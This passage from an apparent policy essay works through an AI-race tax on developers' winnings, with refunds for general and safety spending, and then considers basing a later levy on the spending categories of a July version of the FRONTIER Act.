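Congress could recover the third instrument by changing the tax's deductions, so that one tax has three settings. Suppose it raises the rate on winnings to 60 percent, refunds 20 cents of every dollar the developers spend, and refunds another 70 cents of each dollar of safety spending. Race spending is then 30, the risk is 6.25 percent and net revenue is 39, which meets all three targets. The tax office still has to identify safety spending, as it did for the subsidy.

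A later Congress might still want a levy, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act offers a possible starting point. Developers would have to add up their spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation over three years to determine which rules applied to them. Taxing that total would be a mistake, because security and evaluation are largely safety work. Lawmakers could instead require developers to report security and evaluation spending separately, and have auditors check how developers classified their spending for a few years before any tax was due.
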